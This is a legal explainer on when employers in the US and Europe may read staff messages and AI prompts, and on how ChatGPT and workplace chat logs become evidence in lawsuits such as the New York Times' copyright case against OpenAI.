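In *O'Connor v. Ortega* (1987), officials at a state hospital investigating a doctor for misconduct searched his office and took personal items from his desk and filing cabinet. The Supreme Court justices agreed that government workers keep their Fourth Amendment rights, but disagreed on how to judge such searches. Four justices said a court should first decide whether the employee could expect privacy, given the "operational realities" of the workplace, such as how freely colleagues walk in and out. If so, the court would ask whether the search was justified at the start and not excessively intrusive for its purpose.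 Justice Antonin Scalia would have skipped the first step because he thought the Amendment covered government offices in general. But he would have allowed searches for work materials or evidence of rule-breaking if private employers would regard them as normal.

The US Supreme Court applied both approaches to electronic messages in *City of Ontario v. Quon* (2010). Ontario, California, gave pagers to its police SWAT team and paid for a fixed number of characters a month. Sergeant Jeff Quon repeatedly went over the limit. His lieutenant had told officers that the city could audit pager messages just like email, but he also told Quon that he did not intend to audit his messages if Quon paid the extra fees, which Quon did. The police chief later wanted to know whether the limit was too low for police work, so the department got two months of transcripts from the pager company, Arch Wireless.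 In August 2002 Quon had sent or received 456 messages during working hours, of which at most 57 concerned work. Some were sexually explicit.

The court upheld the search unanimously. It thought workplace norms were changing too fast to decide whether Quon could expect privacy, so it assumed that he could. It still found the search reasonable, because the search had a work-related purpose and covered only two months, and an investigator had removed the messages Quon sent off duty. The appeals court had objected that the chief could have used less intrusive methods, such as warning Quon in advance or letting him black out personal messages, but the justices replied that a search does not have to be the least intrusive one possible. Scalia agreed with the result but called the changing times "a feeble excuse for disregard of duty".

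### The federal statutes on messages

The Electronic Communications Privacy Act covers private employers too. It includes the federal wiretap law, which covers messages in transit, and the Stored Communications Act. Both have exceptions that employers can use.

One exception is consent, which employers usually obtain through a policy that staff sign. The other covers providers of the communication service. Courts have interpreted it as giving employers that run their own systems broad discretion to read what is on them, according to the legal site UpCounsel. According to an OpenStax textbook, an employer likely breaks no law by monitoring everything an employee does on a company-supplied laptop, whether business or personal.

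Many employers now rent their chat systems from companies such as Slack, and *Quon* suggests this could limit their access to employees' messages. Arch Wireless kept the pager messages on its own servers, and the appeals court held that it had violated the Stored Communications Act by giving them to the city, even though the city was the customer. The Supreme Court declined to review that part of the ruling. The risk of a similar ruling may be one reason Slack requires employers on its cheaper plans to show members' consent or a legal basis before it exports direct messages.

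A well-drafted policy can establish employees' consent to monitoring, but its effect depends on the wording. UpCounsel gives the example of a company that promises to check personal messages only to see whether they contain business content. Employees who sign that policy have probably not agreed to let the company read their personal messages in full. Saying that the company "might" monitor messages may also have a different legal effect from saying that it will.

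### The four *Asia Global* factors

Employees of private companies can also sue under state law for intrusion upon seclusion, but they usually struggle to show that reading work messages was offensive enough. In *Smyth v. Pillsbury* (1996), a federal court in Pennsylvania found that a man had no reasonable expectation of privacy in unprofessional emails he sent his supervisor on the company's system, even though the company had assured staff that it would not use their emails against them.

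The test that courts often use for work email comes from a dispute over legal privilege. Asia Global Crossing, a telecommunications company, went bankrupt, and its trustee sought emails that its senior officers had left on the company's system, as eDiscovery Law's *Privilege Not Necessarily Waived Where Email Between Employee and Personal Attorney Maintained* recounts. Some were messages to the officers' personal lawyers. To decide whether the officers could expect those messages to stay confidential, the bankruptcy court asked four questions in 2005:

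1. Does the company ban personal or other objectionable use?
2. Does it monitor the employee's computer or email?
3. Do third parties have a right of access to the computer or email?
4. Did the company tell the employee about its use and monitoring policies, or did the employee know about them anyway?

The evidence about Asia Global's policies was unclear, so the court could not conclude that the officers had lost their privilege by using company email.

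An employer can settle the first and fourth questions with a handbook and the second by monitoring. The third fits current tools less well. An outside provider now stores every message in Slack or Copilot, so a literal reading would always count against the employee. Courts will need to distinguish providers that merely store messages from outsiders who have a right to read them.

### When a written policy settles the matter

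A policy is strong evidence that the employee knew the employer might read her messages, and it can also count as consent under the federal statutes. In *Scott v. Beth Israel Medical Center* (2007), a New York court applied the *Asia Global* factors and decided that a hospital employee had not written to his lawyer in confidence, because he used the hospital's email. eDiscovery Law notes that the hospital's policy, which banned personal use, defeated his claim. A standard confidentiality warning at the bottom of the emails made no difference.

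A policy change can also affect messages sent before it. EPIC's *Workplace Privacy* describes *United States v. Hamilton*, in which a man lost the privilege that normally protects messages between spouses. He had emailed his wife from a work computer and did nothing to protect the emails after his employer changed its policy.

Employers sometimes lose because their policy does not clearly cover the service the employee used. Marina Stengart, a nursing director at a home-care company, emailed her lawyer from a work laptop in December 2007 through her personal Yahoo account. She never saved the password on the laptop, but its browser kept copies of the pages she viewed. After she left and sued for discrimination, the company's experts recovered seven or eight of the emails. The company had reserved the right to review "all matters on the company's media systems and services".

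In *Stengart v. Loving Care* (2010), the New Jersey Supreme Court ruled that an employee could expect privacy in emails she sent her lawyer from a company laptop through her personal webmail account. The company's policy allowed occasional personal use and did not mention personal webmail or warn that the laptop stored copies of it. The court added that even a clear ban on all personal use would not have entitled the company to read her emails with her lawyer. The company could discipline her for spending much of the working day on them, but it did not need to read them to do that. Courts in other states are not bound by this decision. A Massachusetts court had reached a similar result in 2006, even though the company manual in that case warned that emails were not confidential.

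An employer's practice can also weaken the effect of its written policy. When Twitter sued Elon Musk in 2022 to make him complete his purchase of the company, it sought emails from his Tesla and SpaceX accounts. Both companies' policies denied employees any privacy in work email. Musk claimed the emails were privileged and submitted affidavits from the companies saying the policies did not apply to him. The Delaware Court of Chancery found Twitter's argument "compelling" in many ways but ruled for Musk. Most employees would struggle to get such affidavits from their employers.

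### State laws that require notice

Several states require employers to tell staff about electronic monitoring. New York's rules appear in *Employers engaged in electronic monitoring; prior notice required* (New York State Senate, 2022). *An Act Concerning the Electronic Surveillance of Employees* (Connecticut General Assembly, 2026) expanded Connecticut's rules. Delaware lets employers choose between two methods of giving notice (Holland & Knight, 2022).

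| State | What employers must do | Maximum civil penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Connecticut | Give written notice of the types of monitoring and where on the premises they may happen, and post it there | $500, then $1,000, then $3,000 for each later offence |
| Delaware | Give notice each day an employee uses the system, or give it once and have the employee acknowledge it | $100 for each violation |
| New York | Give written notice on hiring, have the employee acknowledge it, and post it | $500, then $1,000, then $3,000 for each later offence |

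Employees cannot sue under these three laws, according to Arnold & Porter's *Law Requires NY Employers to Notify Employees* (2022). The state has to enforce them, and the penalties are too small to worry a large company.

Connecticut also lets employers monitor without notice if they reasonably believe that staff are breaking the law, violating someone's legal rights or creating a hostile workplace, and that monitoring may produce evidence. That covers many of the investigations in which an employer would want to read private messages. Since 1 October 2026, Connecticut employers that monitor staff have had to give recruits a plain-language statement of this exception before they start work. The law applies to information collected on the employer's premises, so it may not protect someone typing at home.

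Maine's employer surveillance law, in force since 29 July 2026, requires employers to tell job applicants about surveillance during interviews and to give staff written notice at least once a year, according to Cardman's *Maine Passes Employer Surveillance Law* (2026). It also bans audiovisual monitoring in an employee's home or car unless the job requires it. California and New Jersey have some kind of notice or consent requirement too, according to Workplace Privacy Report's *Deadline Imminent for Connecticut's Expanded Electronic Monitoring Law* (2026), which also advises Connecticut employers to check whether their chatbots and AI note-takers require new notices.

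These laws make secret monitoring less common, but they don't require employers to have a good reason to monitor. They can also weaken an employee's legal position. New York's notice must tell staff that the employer may monitor any of their email and internet use at any time. An employee who acknowledges the notice gives her employer evidence on the fourth *Asia Global* question, whether she knew about the monitoring.

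### The European approach

Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights, which binds the EU countries and others such as the United Kingdom, protects private life and correspondence. The European Court of Human Rights has applied this to private employers by asking whether national courts properly protected the employee.

Bogdan Bărbulescu, a sales engineer in Romania, set up a Yahoo Messenger account at his employer's request to answer customers' questions. The company banned personal use of its equipment, and he had signed a copy of the rules. In July 2007 the company recorded his messages for about a week. He told his managers that he used the account only for work, and 50 minutes later they showed him a 45-page transcript of his conversations with his brother and his fiancée, some of them intimate. The company dismissed him, and the Romanian courts upheld the dismissal.

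In 2016 a seven-judge chamber of the European court found no violation of his rights. The Grand Chamber, with 17 judges, reversed that result by eleven votes to six, as the court announced in *Monitoring of an employee's electronic communications amounted to a breach* (2017). In the judgment, the European Court of Human Rights' *Bărbulescu v. Romania*, the majority doubted how much privacy he could reasonably have expected under such strict rules. They held that Article 8 protected him anyway, because an employer's instructions cannot reduce private social life at work "to zero". National courts should ask six questions:

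1. Did the employer clearly warn the employee about the monitoring, normally before it began?
2. How far did it go? Reading messages is more intrusive than recording when someone sent them, and it matters how much the employer collected, for how long, and how many people saw it.
3. Did the employer have a legitimate reason? It needs a weightier one to read the content.
4. Could it have achieved its aim with a less intrusive method?
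5. What were the consequences for the employee, and did the employer use the results for the purpose it had declared?
6. Did the employee have adequate safeguards? In particular, the employer should not be able to read the content unless it has warned the employee of that possibility.

The company failed the first question because, although it told Bărbulescu about the ban, it did not tell him in time that it might read his messages. Even a perfect warning would not have answered the third and fourth questions. One Romanian court had justified the monitoring by citing the risks of damage to computer systems, illegal activity online and leaks of trade secrets. The Grand Chamber called these risks theoretical because nobody had suggested that Bărbulescu created any of them. The human rights organisation Liberties similarly warns employers in *ECHR* that a general notice in their internal rules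 does not necessarily show a real reason for monitoring.

European law differs most from *Quon* in requiring courts to consider whether the employer could have managed without reading the messages. In *Quon*, the US Supreme Court refused to require the least intrusive search.

The ruling still leaves countries wide discretion over how to regulate monitoring. Its six questions are factors to weigh, so an employer with a specific suspicion, a clear warning and a narrow search has a good chance of winning. Suciu (2017), in *ECtHR 5 September 2017 (Barbulescu), Application no. 61496/08, Privacy*, worries that employers could still use a ban on personal use as a pretext for dismissing unwanted staff. She adds that Bărbulescu had no way to reopen his case in Romania.

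### Data protection law and staff representatives

In the EU, the GDPR also requires employers to have a legal ground for reading employees' messages. Consent is rarely valid because an employee can't easily refuse her boss. Employers often rely instead on their legitimate interests, which they must weigh against the employee's. They must also tell staff why they collect the data. The conditions are stricter for health information, so a search that turns up messages about an employee's chest pains is harder to justify than one that turns up messages about a late invoice. She can use her right of access with her employer as well as the provider, and the response might reveal a search she wasn't told about.

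The European Trade Union Confederation argued in Bărbulescu's case that employers should have to inform staff representatives before processing employees' data. The court did not add this to its list, but some countries' laws require it. In Germany, a works council, which employees elect to represent them, has a right to co-decide on technical systems that can monitor staff, so an employer can't introduce such monitoring just by notifying staff.

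A works council's power depends on what the employer can see. In January 2024 the Hamburg labour court rejected a works council's attempt to stop a company from letting staff use ChatGPT through private accounts, because the company had no access to what they typed. An employer that stores prompts in searchable mailboxes could not argue that it has no access to them.

### Three cases

No court seems to have decided, in 2025 or 2026, whether an employer may read the prompts an employee types into a work AI account. It is less clear whether any regulator has issued guidance on prompts specifically. The American rulings on AI chats concern other questions. *AI, Privilege, and the Future of Confidentiality in the Workplace and Beyond* (Lou-Magnuson, Hazlett and Mydland, 2026) discusses *United States v. Heppner*, which is about privilege. Fisher Phillips' *Can Your AI Chat History Be Used Against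 You in a Lawsuit?* describes a Michigan case in which an employer asked the court for a former employee's ChatGPT prompts as evidence. The older cases on email and pagers are therefore the best guide.

#### A Slack direct message

An employee who messages a colleague that her manager is "building a case to fire me" has almost no privacy claim against her employer if it is a private American company with an ordinary computer policy. The company owns the workspace, has told her that it may read messages, and can point to that notice as consent. Her best argument is that the company promised not to read direct messages, but *Smyth* suggests that this might also fail. If she works for a city, the search must also have a proper purpose and scope. Reading her messages from the two weeks around her complaint would probably meet that standard, but reading two years of her chats with a friend might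 not.

Even if she loses the privacy claim, the company may not be allowed to dismiss her for the message. Federal labour law protects some discussions between colleagues about working conditions, and retaliating against her for her complaint in the spring could be illegal whatever the company found in Slack.

A European employer would need a reason connected to the employee to search her conversations. A colleague's allegation that she had bullied someone could qualify, but curiosity about what she thinks of her manager would not. The employer should then search only a limited period and a few relevant conversations. Marking messages as personal can also matter. The French government told the court in Bărbulescu's case that French law presumes messages on work equipment are professional unless the employee clearly marks them as personal. The employer can ask a court to let a bailiff open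 marked messages.

#### A prompt to the employer's Copilot

If an employee asks her company's Copilot about her chest pains, an American court would probably treat the prompt much like work email. Her case is slightly weaker than it would be for a Slack message to a colleague, because no colleague has a privacy interest in the conversation. She could argue that the company's policy covers email and the internet but not AI. The city's written policy in *Quon* similarly did not cover pagers, but a lieutenant filled that gap by telling officers that the rules applied. *Stengart* helps her little, because the gap in that policy concerned a personal account.

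In Europe, a prompt may not count as "correspondence", since nobody is at the other end, but this probably doesn't matter much. The European Court of Human Rights has extended similar protection to information from monitoring someone's internet use, and an employee's question about a heart condition is plainly part of her private life. She would have a stronger objection if a broad mailbox search returned her prompt by accident. Microsoft's tools let an investigator leave Copilot out or restrict the dates, so an employer that did neither would find it hard to show that no less intrusive method was available.

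#### A personal ChatGPT account on a work laptop

An employee who uses a personal, password-protected ChatGPT account on a company laptop is in the position closest to *Stengart*. The company may obtain the chat from a copy on the laptop or from software that captures web traffic. If the company's policy does not mention personal accounts, she has a reasonable argument that she expected privacy. But the New Jersey ruling rested partly on the special status of conversations with a lawyer, and ChatGPT is not a lawyer. A policy stating that the company records the content of personal accounts on its equipment would therefore probably defeat her claim, although it could not have defeated Stengart's.

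The employer would take a greater legal risk if it used a password saved on the laptop to open ChatGPT and read her history. The provider exception would not help the company, because it doesn't provide that service, and consent to monitoring of a laptop may not cover an account stored elsewhere. The Stored Communications Act may not apply to ChatGPT, as the California judge's ruling on the Tumbler Ridge logs suggests, but she could still sue for intrusion upon seclusion. In *Quon*, the Supreme Court remarked that searching an officer's personal email account would have been far more intrusive than auditing his work pager.

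A European employer would have the most difficulty justifying reading an employee's chats. Bărbulescu won his case even though he had opened his account for work and broken a clear ban on personal use. An employer that wants to keep trade secrets out of ChatGPT can block the site or record only that someone visited it, so it would need a strong reason to read what an employee wrote there about her heart.

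## Chat logs as evidence in civil lawsuits

An employer that had no right to read an employee's personal ChatGPT conversations may still get them through discovery if she sues the company, even if she thought they were private. Courts also restrict deletion by requiring anyone who expects a lawsuit to keep records that could be relevant to it.

### When the duty to keep a chat begins

People and companies can mostly delete their records until a dispute arises. A federal appeals court held in *Fujitsu v. Federal Express* (2001) that the duty to preserve evidence begins when a party knows that the evidence is relevant to a lawsuit, or should know that it may be relevant to a future one. The party must then suspend routine deletion and put a legal hold on the records.

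A company's duty to preserve messages can begin before anyone files a complaint. Laura Zubulake sued the bank UBS for sex discrimination, and some of her colleagues' emails were missing. In 2003 Judge Shira Scheindlin held that the bank's duty had begun about four months before Zubulake made a formal complaint, because nearly everyone who worked with her already thought she might sue. More emails were later found to be lost, and the judge allowed the jury to assume that they would have hurt the bank's case. In 2005 the jury awarded Zubulake about $29 million.

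Suppose a company automatically deletes Teams chats after 30 days and receives a letter from an employee's lawyer on 20 April 2026. A message her manager wrote about her on 1 March is already gone, and the company did nothing wrong if nobody there expected a lawsuit in March. But if the company doesn't turn off automatic deletion, a message he wrote on 25 March will be deleted on 24 April, and a court could punish the company for losing it.

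The employee has the same duty to preserve evidence. She may only have been worried when she asked an assistant on 1 March whether her performance plan looked like retaliation. But if she also asked how much people win in such cases, she would struggle to argue that she did not expect a lawsuit when she deleted the chat nine days later. A surviving copy of the chat could show when her duty began.

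### Whose records, and how much of them

The federal rules let a party demand documents in the other side's "possession, custody, or control". An employee controls her personal ChatGPT history because she can open and copy it, so in a lawsuit between them, her employer's lawyers would request it from her. The employer controls the chats in its workplace accounts. OpenAI takes this view of its largest customers' chats. The News Plaintiffs (2026), a group of publishers suing OpenAI for copyright infringement, report in a court filing that it denies having possession, custody or control of ChatGPT Enterprise logs.

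Temporary chats are harder to classify because the provider may hold a copy that the user cannot open. Some courts ask whether a party has the practical ability to obtain a record, and a user might be able to get the provider's copy through a privacy request for her data.

Lawyers can also subpoena the provider. Where the Stored Communications Act applies, it blocks most subpoenas for the contents of messages because it has no exception for civil lawsuits. Email and social media companies regularly refuse them for this reason, and judges then tell the account holder to produce the messages instead. Courts have not settled whether AI providers can refuse for the same reason.

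The information a party requests must be relevant to a claim or defence and proportionate. To decide whether a request is proportionate, judges weigh the stakes, the parties' resources and access to the information, and whether the burden exceeds the likely benefit. If the employee claims that retaliation made her ill, her questions about chest pains are relevant to what she suffered and what caused it. Her employer could probably obtain the chats from that period about her health or her manager, but it should not obtain her whole history, including unrelated chats about recipes or a friend's divorce. Normally her own lawyer would search the account and hand over the matching chats, so the employer would not see the rest.

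### What a court can do about lost messages

Federal Rule of Civil Procedure 37(e) governs the loss of electronic records that a party should have kept. It applies only if the party failed to take reasonable steps to preserve them and nobody can restore or replace them. If an employee deletes a Slack message that her colleague still has, the rule doesn't apply because the colleague's copy can replace it.

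If the records cannot be recovered, the penalty depends on the harm and the motive. If the loss has prejudiced the other side, the court can order measures "no greater than necessary to cure the prejudice", such as barring the party that lost the records from using related evidence or making it pay legal fees. The harshest measures require a finding that the party intended to deprive its opponent of the information. The judge may then presume that the lost messages were unfavourable, tell the jury that it may or must do so, or decide the case against the party.

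Before the rule changed in 2015, some federal courts would presume that missing messages were unfavorable to a party that had lost them through negligence. The presumption now requires intent, and forgetting to change a setting does not qualify. Intent is hard to prove without the missing messages, so judges tend to look at what the party knew and what it did next.

### Google's disappearing chats

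Google's internal chat system deleted one-to-one messages after 24 hours unless an employee turned history on. When the game developer Epic Games sued over the Google Play store in August 2020, Google put legal holds on hundreds of employees but did not turn off the automatic deletion. It told staff under a hold to avoid discussing the case in chat, or to turn history on if they did, which in effect let each employee decide which chats to preserve.

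In February 2023, Google changed its system so that employees under a legal hold could no longer turn chat history off. The next month, Judge James Donato ruled that Google had intended to keep the chats out of the case. He ordered the company to pay the legal costs of the dispute over the chats, and later told the jury it could infer that the deleted messages would have been unfavourable to Google. Epic won in December 2023, but it is unclear how much the instruction contributed, because the jury also heard plenty of other evidence.

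The US Department of Justice raised the same chats in its two antitrust cases against Google, one over search and one over advertising technology. Both judges also criticized Google but did not penalize it over the chats.

| Case | Who decided the facts | The court's view of the chats | Consequence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epic (California, 2023) | Jury | Google intended to withhold evidence | Legal costs, and an instruction that the jury could assume the worst |
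| Search (Washington DC, 2024) | Judge Amit Mehta | Google had left preservation to employees, which any company does at its own peril | None, because penalties would not have changed his findings on liability |
| Advertising technology (Virginia, 2025) | Judge Leonie Brinkema | Google's disregard of its duty might well deserve a penalty | None, because the surviving evidence was enough to find it liable |

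The type of trial explains much of the difference. A jury needs an instruction before it can hold missing messages against a party, while a judge deciding without a jury can find for the other side on the remaining evidence. The leniency is still a little unsatisfying. If courts punish deletion only when the remaining evidence is too weak for the other side to win, a company can reasonably take the chance that deleting messages will bring no extra penalty.

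In January 2024 the Justice Department's antitrust division and the Federal Trade Commission updated their standard letters and subpoenas to explicitly cover collaboration tools and disappearing messages. They warned that failing to preserve such messages could lead to prosecution for obstruction of justice. Federal prosecutors also consider a company's rules on messaging apps when they assess how well it polices itself. Financial firms must keep business messages even when there is no lawsuit, and the Securities and Exchange Commission has fined dozens of them because staff did business by text or WhatsApp.

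Courts can also penalise small businesses and individuals for deleting chats. In *FTC v. Noland*, the people running a supplement-selling scheme learned that the FTC was investigating, then moved their conversations to Signal and set messages to delete automatically. In 2021 an Arizona federal judge decided to presume that the lost messages were unfavourable to them.

Employers therefore face risks whether they keep messages or delete them. If a company keeps every message, its opponents can obtain years of careless remarks, including those of employees who have no part in the dispute. If it deletes messages quickly, it may lose some that would have helped it, and it faces penalties if it doesn't stop deleting in time. The usual answer, which is lawful, is to adopt a short retention period before any dispute exists and suspend deletion as soon as one appears. The US Supreme Court accepted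 in *Arthur Andersen v. United States* (2005) that businesses commonly have retention policies partly to keep information from others, including the government.

In October 2025, a judge in the publishers' copyright case also ordered OpenAI to produce its own Slack messages and emails about training its models and deleting material that came from Library Genesis, a pirate library, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Must Produce Slack Messages About IP Risks, Data Deletion* (2025). She rejected most of OpenAI's claims that the documents were confidential.

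### The OpenAI copyright case

The New York Times sued OpenAI and Microsoft on 27 December 2023, and other publishers and authors brought similar claims. The plaintiffs say that OpenAI copied their work to train its models and that ChatGPT sometimes reproduces it. To show how often, the publishers wanted to see what ChatGPT had told its users, so conversations of people unconnected to the dispute became evidence.

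#### The deleted chats

In January 2025 the publishers asked the court to stop OpenAI from deleting logs. Magistrate Judge Ona Wang refused to make the company keep all its logs, but asked whether it could set aside the chats that users wanted deleted, or anonymise them. OpenAI cited its users' wishes and privacy laws around the world. Four months later, it still had not told her whether it would do either.

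Wang's *Order* (2025), issued on 13 May, required OpenAI to "preserve and segregate all output log data that would otherwise be deleted", even when a user had asked for deletion or a privacy law might require it. The order covered the Free, Plus, Pro and Team versions of ChatGPT, and businesses using the API without zero data retention. Two weeks later, Wang confirmed that the order excluded ChatGPT Enterprise.

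The publishers suspected that people who used ChatGPT to get around a paywall would be especially likely to delete the chat afterwards. OpenAI called this speculation and argued that the order to preserve deleted chats forced it to break its promises to customers. Both sides had a point, since the publishers could not test their theory without the deleted chats, but preserving them meant overriding millions of people's decisions to delete them.

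OpenAI and the publishers then made a deal that ended the general duty on 26 September 2025. MLex's *OpenAI freed from US chat-preservation order in discovery deal with news outlets* (2025) reported that OpenAI still had to keep the data it already held, except chats from the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the United Kingdom. OpenAI also agreed to preserve the output of certain accounts. It described the remaining data as limited, dating from April to September 2025 and controlled by a small legal and security team, and said it would not give the data to the publishers "at this time".

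A user in Chicago who deleted a chat on 10 July 2025 would normally have expected OpenAI to erase it by 9 August. Under the order and the later deal, the chat should have survived at least into the autumn. A user in Paris was in a better position after September. The GDPR allows a company to keep data to comply with a legal obligation, but only one under EU or national law, so an American court order is an awkward basis for storing a Parisian's deleted chats.

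Even the Chicago chat may not exist. The publishers allege that OpenAI considered complying with the order, decided it would be hard, and kept deleting chats. OpenAI has said that it stored the chats separately and securely. Outsiders can't check the testimony the publishers rely on because it is blacked out in the public version of their filing, but Wang referred in February 2026 to "an ongoing issue about how and whether" OpenAI had complied.

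#### The 20 million conversations

The sample the publishers received is separate from this store of deleted chats. It came from consumer conversations dated December 2022 to November 2024 and excluded business and API customers, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI to Appeal Ruling to Turn Over ChatGPT User Logs* (2025).

The publishers first proposed a sample of 1.4 billion conversations and later asked for 120 million. OpenAI offered 20 million, and the publishers accepted. In October 2025 the two sides disagreed about the terms. The publishers expected all 20 million conversations, while OpenAI proposed to search the sample for their material and hand over only the matches. In November, Wang ordered OpenAI to hand over the full sample.

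OpenAI (2025) objected that, by the publishers' own estimates, only 0.001 to 0.006 per cent of the conversations were relevant, or 200 to 1,200 in a sample of 20 million. The rest would include letters to partners, money worries and questions about immigration. OpenAI called the disclosure potentially one of the largest transfers of private information a federal court had ever ordered, and complained that Wang had not considered proportionality.

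Judge Sidney Stein, who oversees the case, upheld her decision on 5 January 2026, finding that she had "adequately balanced" privacy against relevance (MLex, *OpenAI must produce 20m anonymized ChatGPT conversations to news outlets*, 2026). The safeguards she relied on were the reduction from tens of billions of logs to 20 million, the removal of identifying details, and a court order restricting how the parties could use the material. According to National Law Review's *When Chats Become Evidence* (2026), Stein also rejected the argument that most of the logs were irrelevant, because conversations that do not reproduce an article may still help to decide whether OpenAI's copying was fair use, a defence OpenAI had raised.

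OpenAI had relied on an appeals court ruling, *SEC v. Rajaratnam* (2010), that protected people whose phone calls the government had secretly recorded. Stein thought ChatGPT users had a weaker claim because they had "voluntarily submitted their communications" to OpenAI, which was lawfully storing them. He also held that a court does not have to choose the least burdensome form of discovery.

The court's reasoning on voluntary submission would support disclosing almost any chat log, because nearly everything people type into an online service reaches the company voluntarily in this sense. It also takes little account of how poorly users understand what they have agreed to.

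The publishers had a stronger case for refusing to let OpenAI run the searches. To estimate how often ChatGPT copies articles, they needed to know what a search missed as well as what it found. A close paraphrase might not match any search term, and only someone with the full sample could look for one. OpenAI's proposal kept the search tools under its own control, but a court could have let a neutral expert run the searches instead, which would have exposed far less to the publishers' lawyers.

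Other providers have resisted less. Anthropic volunteered a sample of five million prompts and answers in a copyright case brought by music publishers. Belanger (2026) reports in *News orgs win fight to access 20M ChatGPT logs* that Microsoft agreed to share 8.1 million Copilot logs with the news organisations, though they complained that the company would not say when.

#### What the safeguards protect

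The chance that the sample contains a particular person's chats depends on how many conversations they had. OpenAI had tens of billions of logs. If the relevant total was 20 billion, each conversation had a one in 1,000 chance of selection. Someone with 100 conversations in the period would have about a 10 per cent chance of having at least one in the sample, and someone with 500 would have about a 39 per cent chance. The true total could be larger, which would lower these figures.

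De-identification should keep the publishers from seeing a person's name, email address or phone number. But it can remove only the details it detects, and it can't reliably remove the story the person tells in the chat. According to the National Law Review, researchers who examined 1,000 leaked ChatGPT conversations found full names, addresses and ID numbers in several of them. Those chats had not gone through OpenAI's filter, so they show what a filter has to catch but don't measure how much it misses.

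OpenAI redacted too much in its first version of the sample, delivered on 15 December 2025. The logs contained more than 19 billion redactions, over a thousand per conversation by Wang's rough count, and she called the result "unusable". OpenAI produced a version with fewer redactions on 22 January 2026, a week before the publishers' deadline for gathering facts. The publishers say this version still hid names and web domains they needed as evidence, including their own.

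After disclosure, a protective order limits who may see the material and forbids its use outside the case, and a lawyer who breaks it risks punishment by the court. OpenAI has also set up controls intended to stop the Times from copying or printing conversations that are not directly relevant, according to its *Reporting the facts about the New York Times' lawsuit*. So a reporter should not be able to look for a celebrity's chats. But lawyers and experts can still read a stranger's account of her chest pains, and the arrangement gives her no way to find out or object. Other plaintiffs have also asked to inspect the whole sample.

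#### 88 million more, and the demand for sanctions

On 9 March 2026 Wang ordered OpenAI to produce another 88 million conversations. *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President's Diary in IP Suit* (Bloomberg Law, 2026) reported that they dated from before the company added a filter to stop ChatGPT from reciting protected text. *OpenAI must produce millions more ChatGPT conversations in US copyright cases* (Whitford and Rubenfeld, 2026) called the conversations "recently discovered" and reported that the two sides would discuss privacy protections in a confidential settlement conference.

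According to the News Plaintiffs, OpenAI had built one collection of 78 million de-identified chats by June 2023, and a second of 10 million, for an internal project that tested how often its models repeated text. The publishers had not known about these collections. In May 2026, OpenAI told them that the larger one had been available for inspection since April 2025 on a computer set up for the case. If so, OpenAI had spent months opposing the handover of chats that the publishers could already have read.

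Copies of the 78 million conversations, which people wrote in ChatGPT's first months, still existed three years later. Deleting an original during that time would not necessarily have removed its copy, because OpenAI had already separated the copy from the user's account.

The publishers asked for sanctions on 9 July 2026, accusing OpenAI of falsely telling the court for two years that it could not search its logs. They also say OpenAI destroyed nearly all its API logs and billions of consumer chats, and compressed tens of billions more into a form it could not search. More than a million conversations chosen for the sample were gone by the time OpenAI produced it, so OpenAI substituted others. The publishers want the judge to bar OpenAI from relying on the sample, to treat it as established that ChatGPT substantially reproduces their work, and to tell the jury so.

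A lawyer for the Daily News told O'Brien and Noveck (2026), in *News outlets urge a judge to sanction OpenAI*, "This motion asks the court to punish OpenAI for hiding and destroying evidence." OpenAI did not immediately comment to them. In its own account of the case, OpenAI accuses the Times of secretly deleting evidence of how Times staff had used OpenAI's models. That account runs to the end of October 2026 and lists no ruling on sanctions, so the request may still be pending.

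Users had deleted many of the billions of missing chats or had asked ChatGPT not to save them, so the publishers are partly asking the court to punish OpenAI for keeping its promises to customers. Those promises don't cancel its duty to preserve evidence, and OpenAI has little excuse for deletions after the May 2025 order if they happened as alleged. Its deletions between January and May are easier to defend, because Wang had just refused to make it preserve everything. The claim that OpenAI misled the court about its search tools does not depend on users' privacy.

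Zero data retention is a better way for providers to avoid this problem than keeping everything in case a court later asks for it, as they might otherwise do, because Rule 37(e) penalizes losing records, not failing to create them.

### The Tumbler Ridge logs

Protective orders keep material private while the two sides exchange it. Once a party files that material with the court, the public generally has a right to see it unless a judge seals it.

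In the negligence lawsuits over the Tumbler Ridge shooting, OpenAI and Altman wanted the shooter's ChatGPT logs to stay sealed. On 3 December 2026, Judge Jacqueline Scott Corley ordered the logs released on 8 December because the defendants had not given specific, compelling reasons that outweighed the public's interest in access. CP24 reports that she thought a blanket seal particularly inappropriate when the press had already published many of the exchanges.

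OpenAI had cited Canadian privacy law, the police investigation and the Stored Communications Act. Corley noted that the police had not asked for secrecy, that the government of British Columbia opposed it, and that nobody in the province had claimed a privacy interest, although the question had been pending for more than a month. She also found that OpenAI had failed to show that the Act applies to ChatGPT.

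The decision is narrower than a ruling that the Act does not cover chatbots, because OpenAI had the burden of justifying a seal and did not meet it. Another judge could decide differently with fuller arguments and a provider resisting a subpoena. Pfefferkorn's argument for applying the Act to AI services therefore remains open, but lawyers who want someone's chats can now cite this decision when they seek them from the provider instead of the user.

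Corley allowed few redactions. She withheld conversations with advice on explosives and other weapons, and gave the parties 14 days to discuss how to file them under seal. She refused the plaintiffs' request to also redact possible sexual content involving a minor, because the lawsuits depend partly on how ChatGPT responded to someone who presented herself as a minor with mental health problems.

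The circumstances were unusual because the user was dead and a magazine had already quoted her chats. A living user whose chats appear in an employment lawsuit would have a much stronger case for redacting her medical details, but she would have to request it herself, since her opponent would have no reason to.

### Ordinary lawsuits

Few people will ever have a judge rule on their chats. The Washington Post found chatbot conversations cited in only 12 public court cases, including criminal ones, over the two years to August 2026, according to TechSpot's *Your ChatGPT conversations could end up in court, and they're not protected* (2026). Lawyers have probably obtained chats in many more cases, because most lawsuits settle and most of what the parties exchange never reaches a public file.

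TechSpot describes the case of a teenager, called R.K.C. in court files, who sued Meta, Snap, TikTok and YouTube in 2023. He blamed them in part for his addiction to their services and his poor mental health. The companies denied his claims, and their lawyers obtained his ChatGPT history. In October 2024 he had told the chatbot that his father expected him to get a million-dollar settlement, and had asked what his father meant by the question of what would make him happy if the money didn't.

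The messages were useful to the companies because a plaintiff who claims damages for his state of mind makes his private reflections relevant, and a remark about money lets the other side suggest a motive for suing. But R.K.C. was also a child asking for help to understand his father. He settled with three of the companies by late July 2026 and dropped his case against Meta. Mike Morgan, a partner at the law firm representing him, said the messages had not affected the outcome. He also said that a fifteen-year-old may tell a chatbot things he would keep from a therapist, a parent or a friend, without realising that they could appear in an expert's report for the other side.

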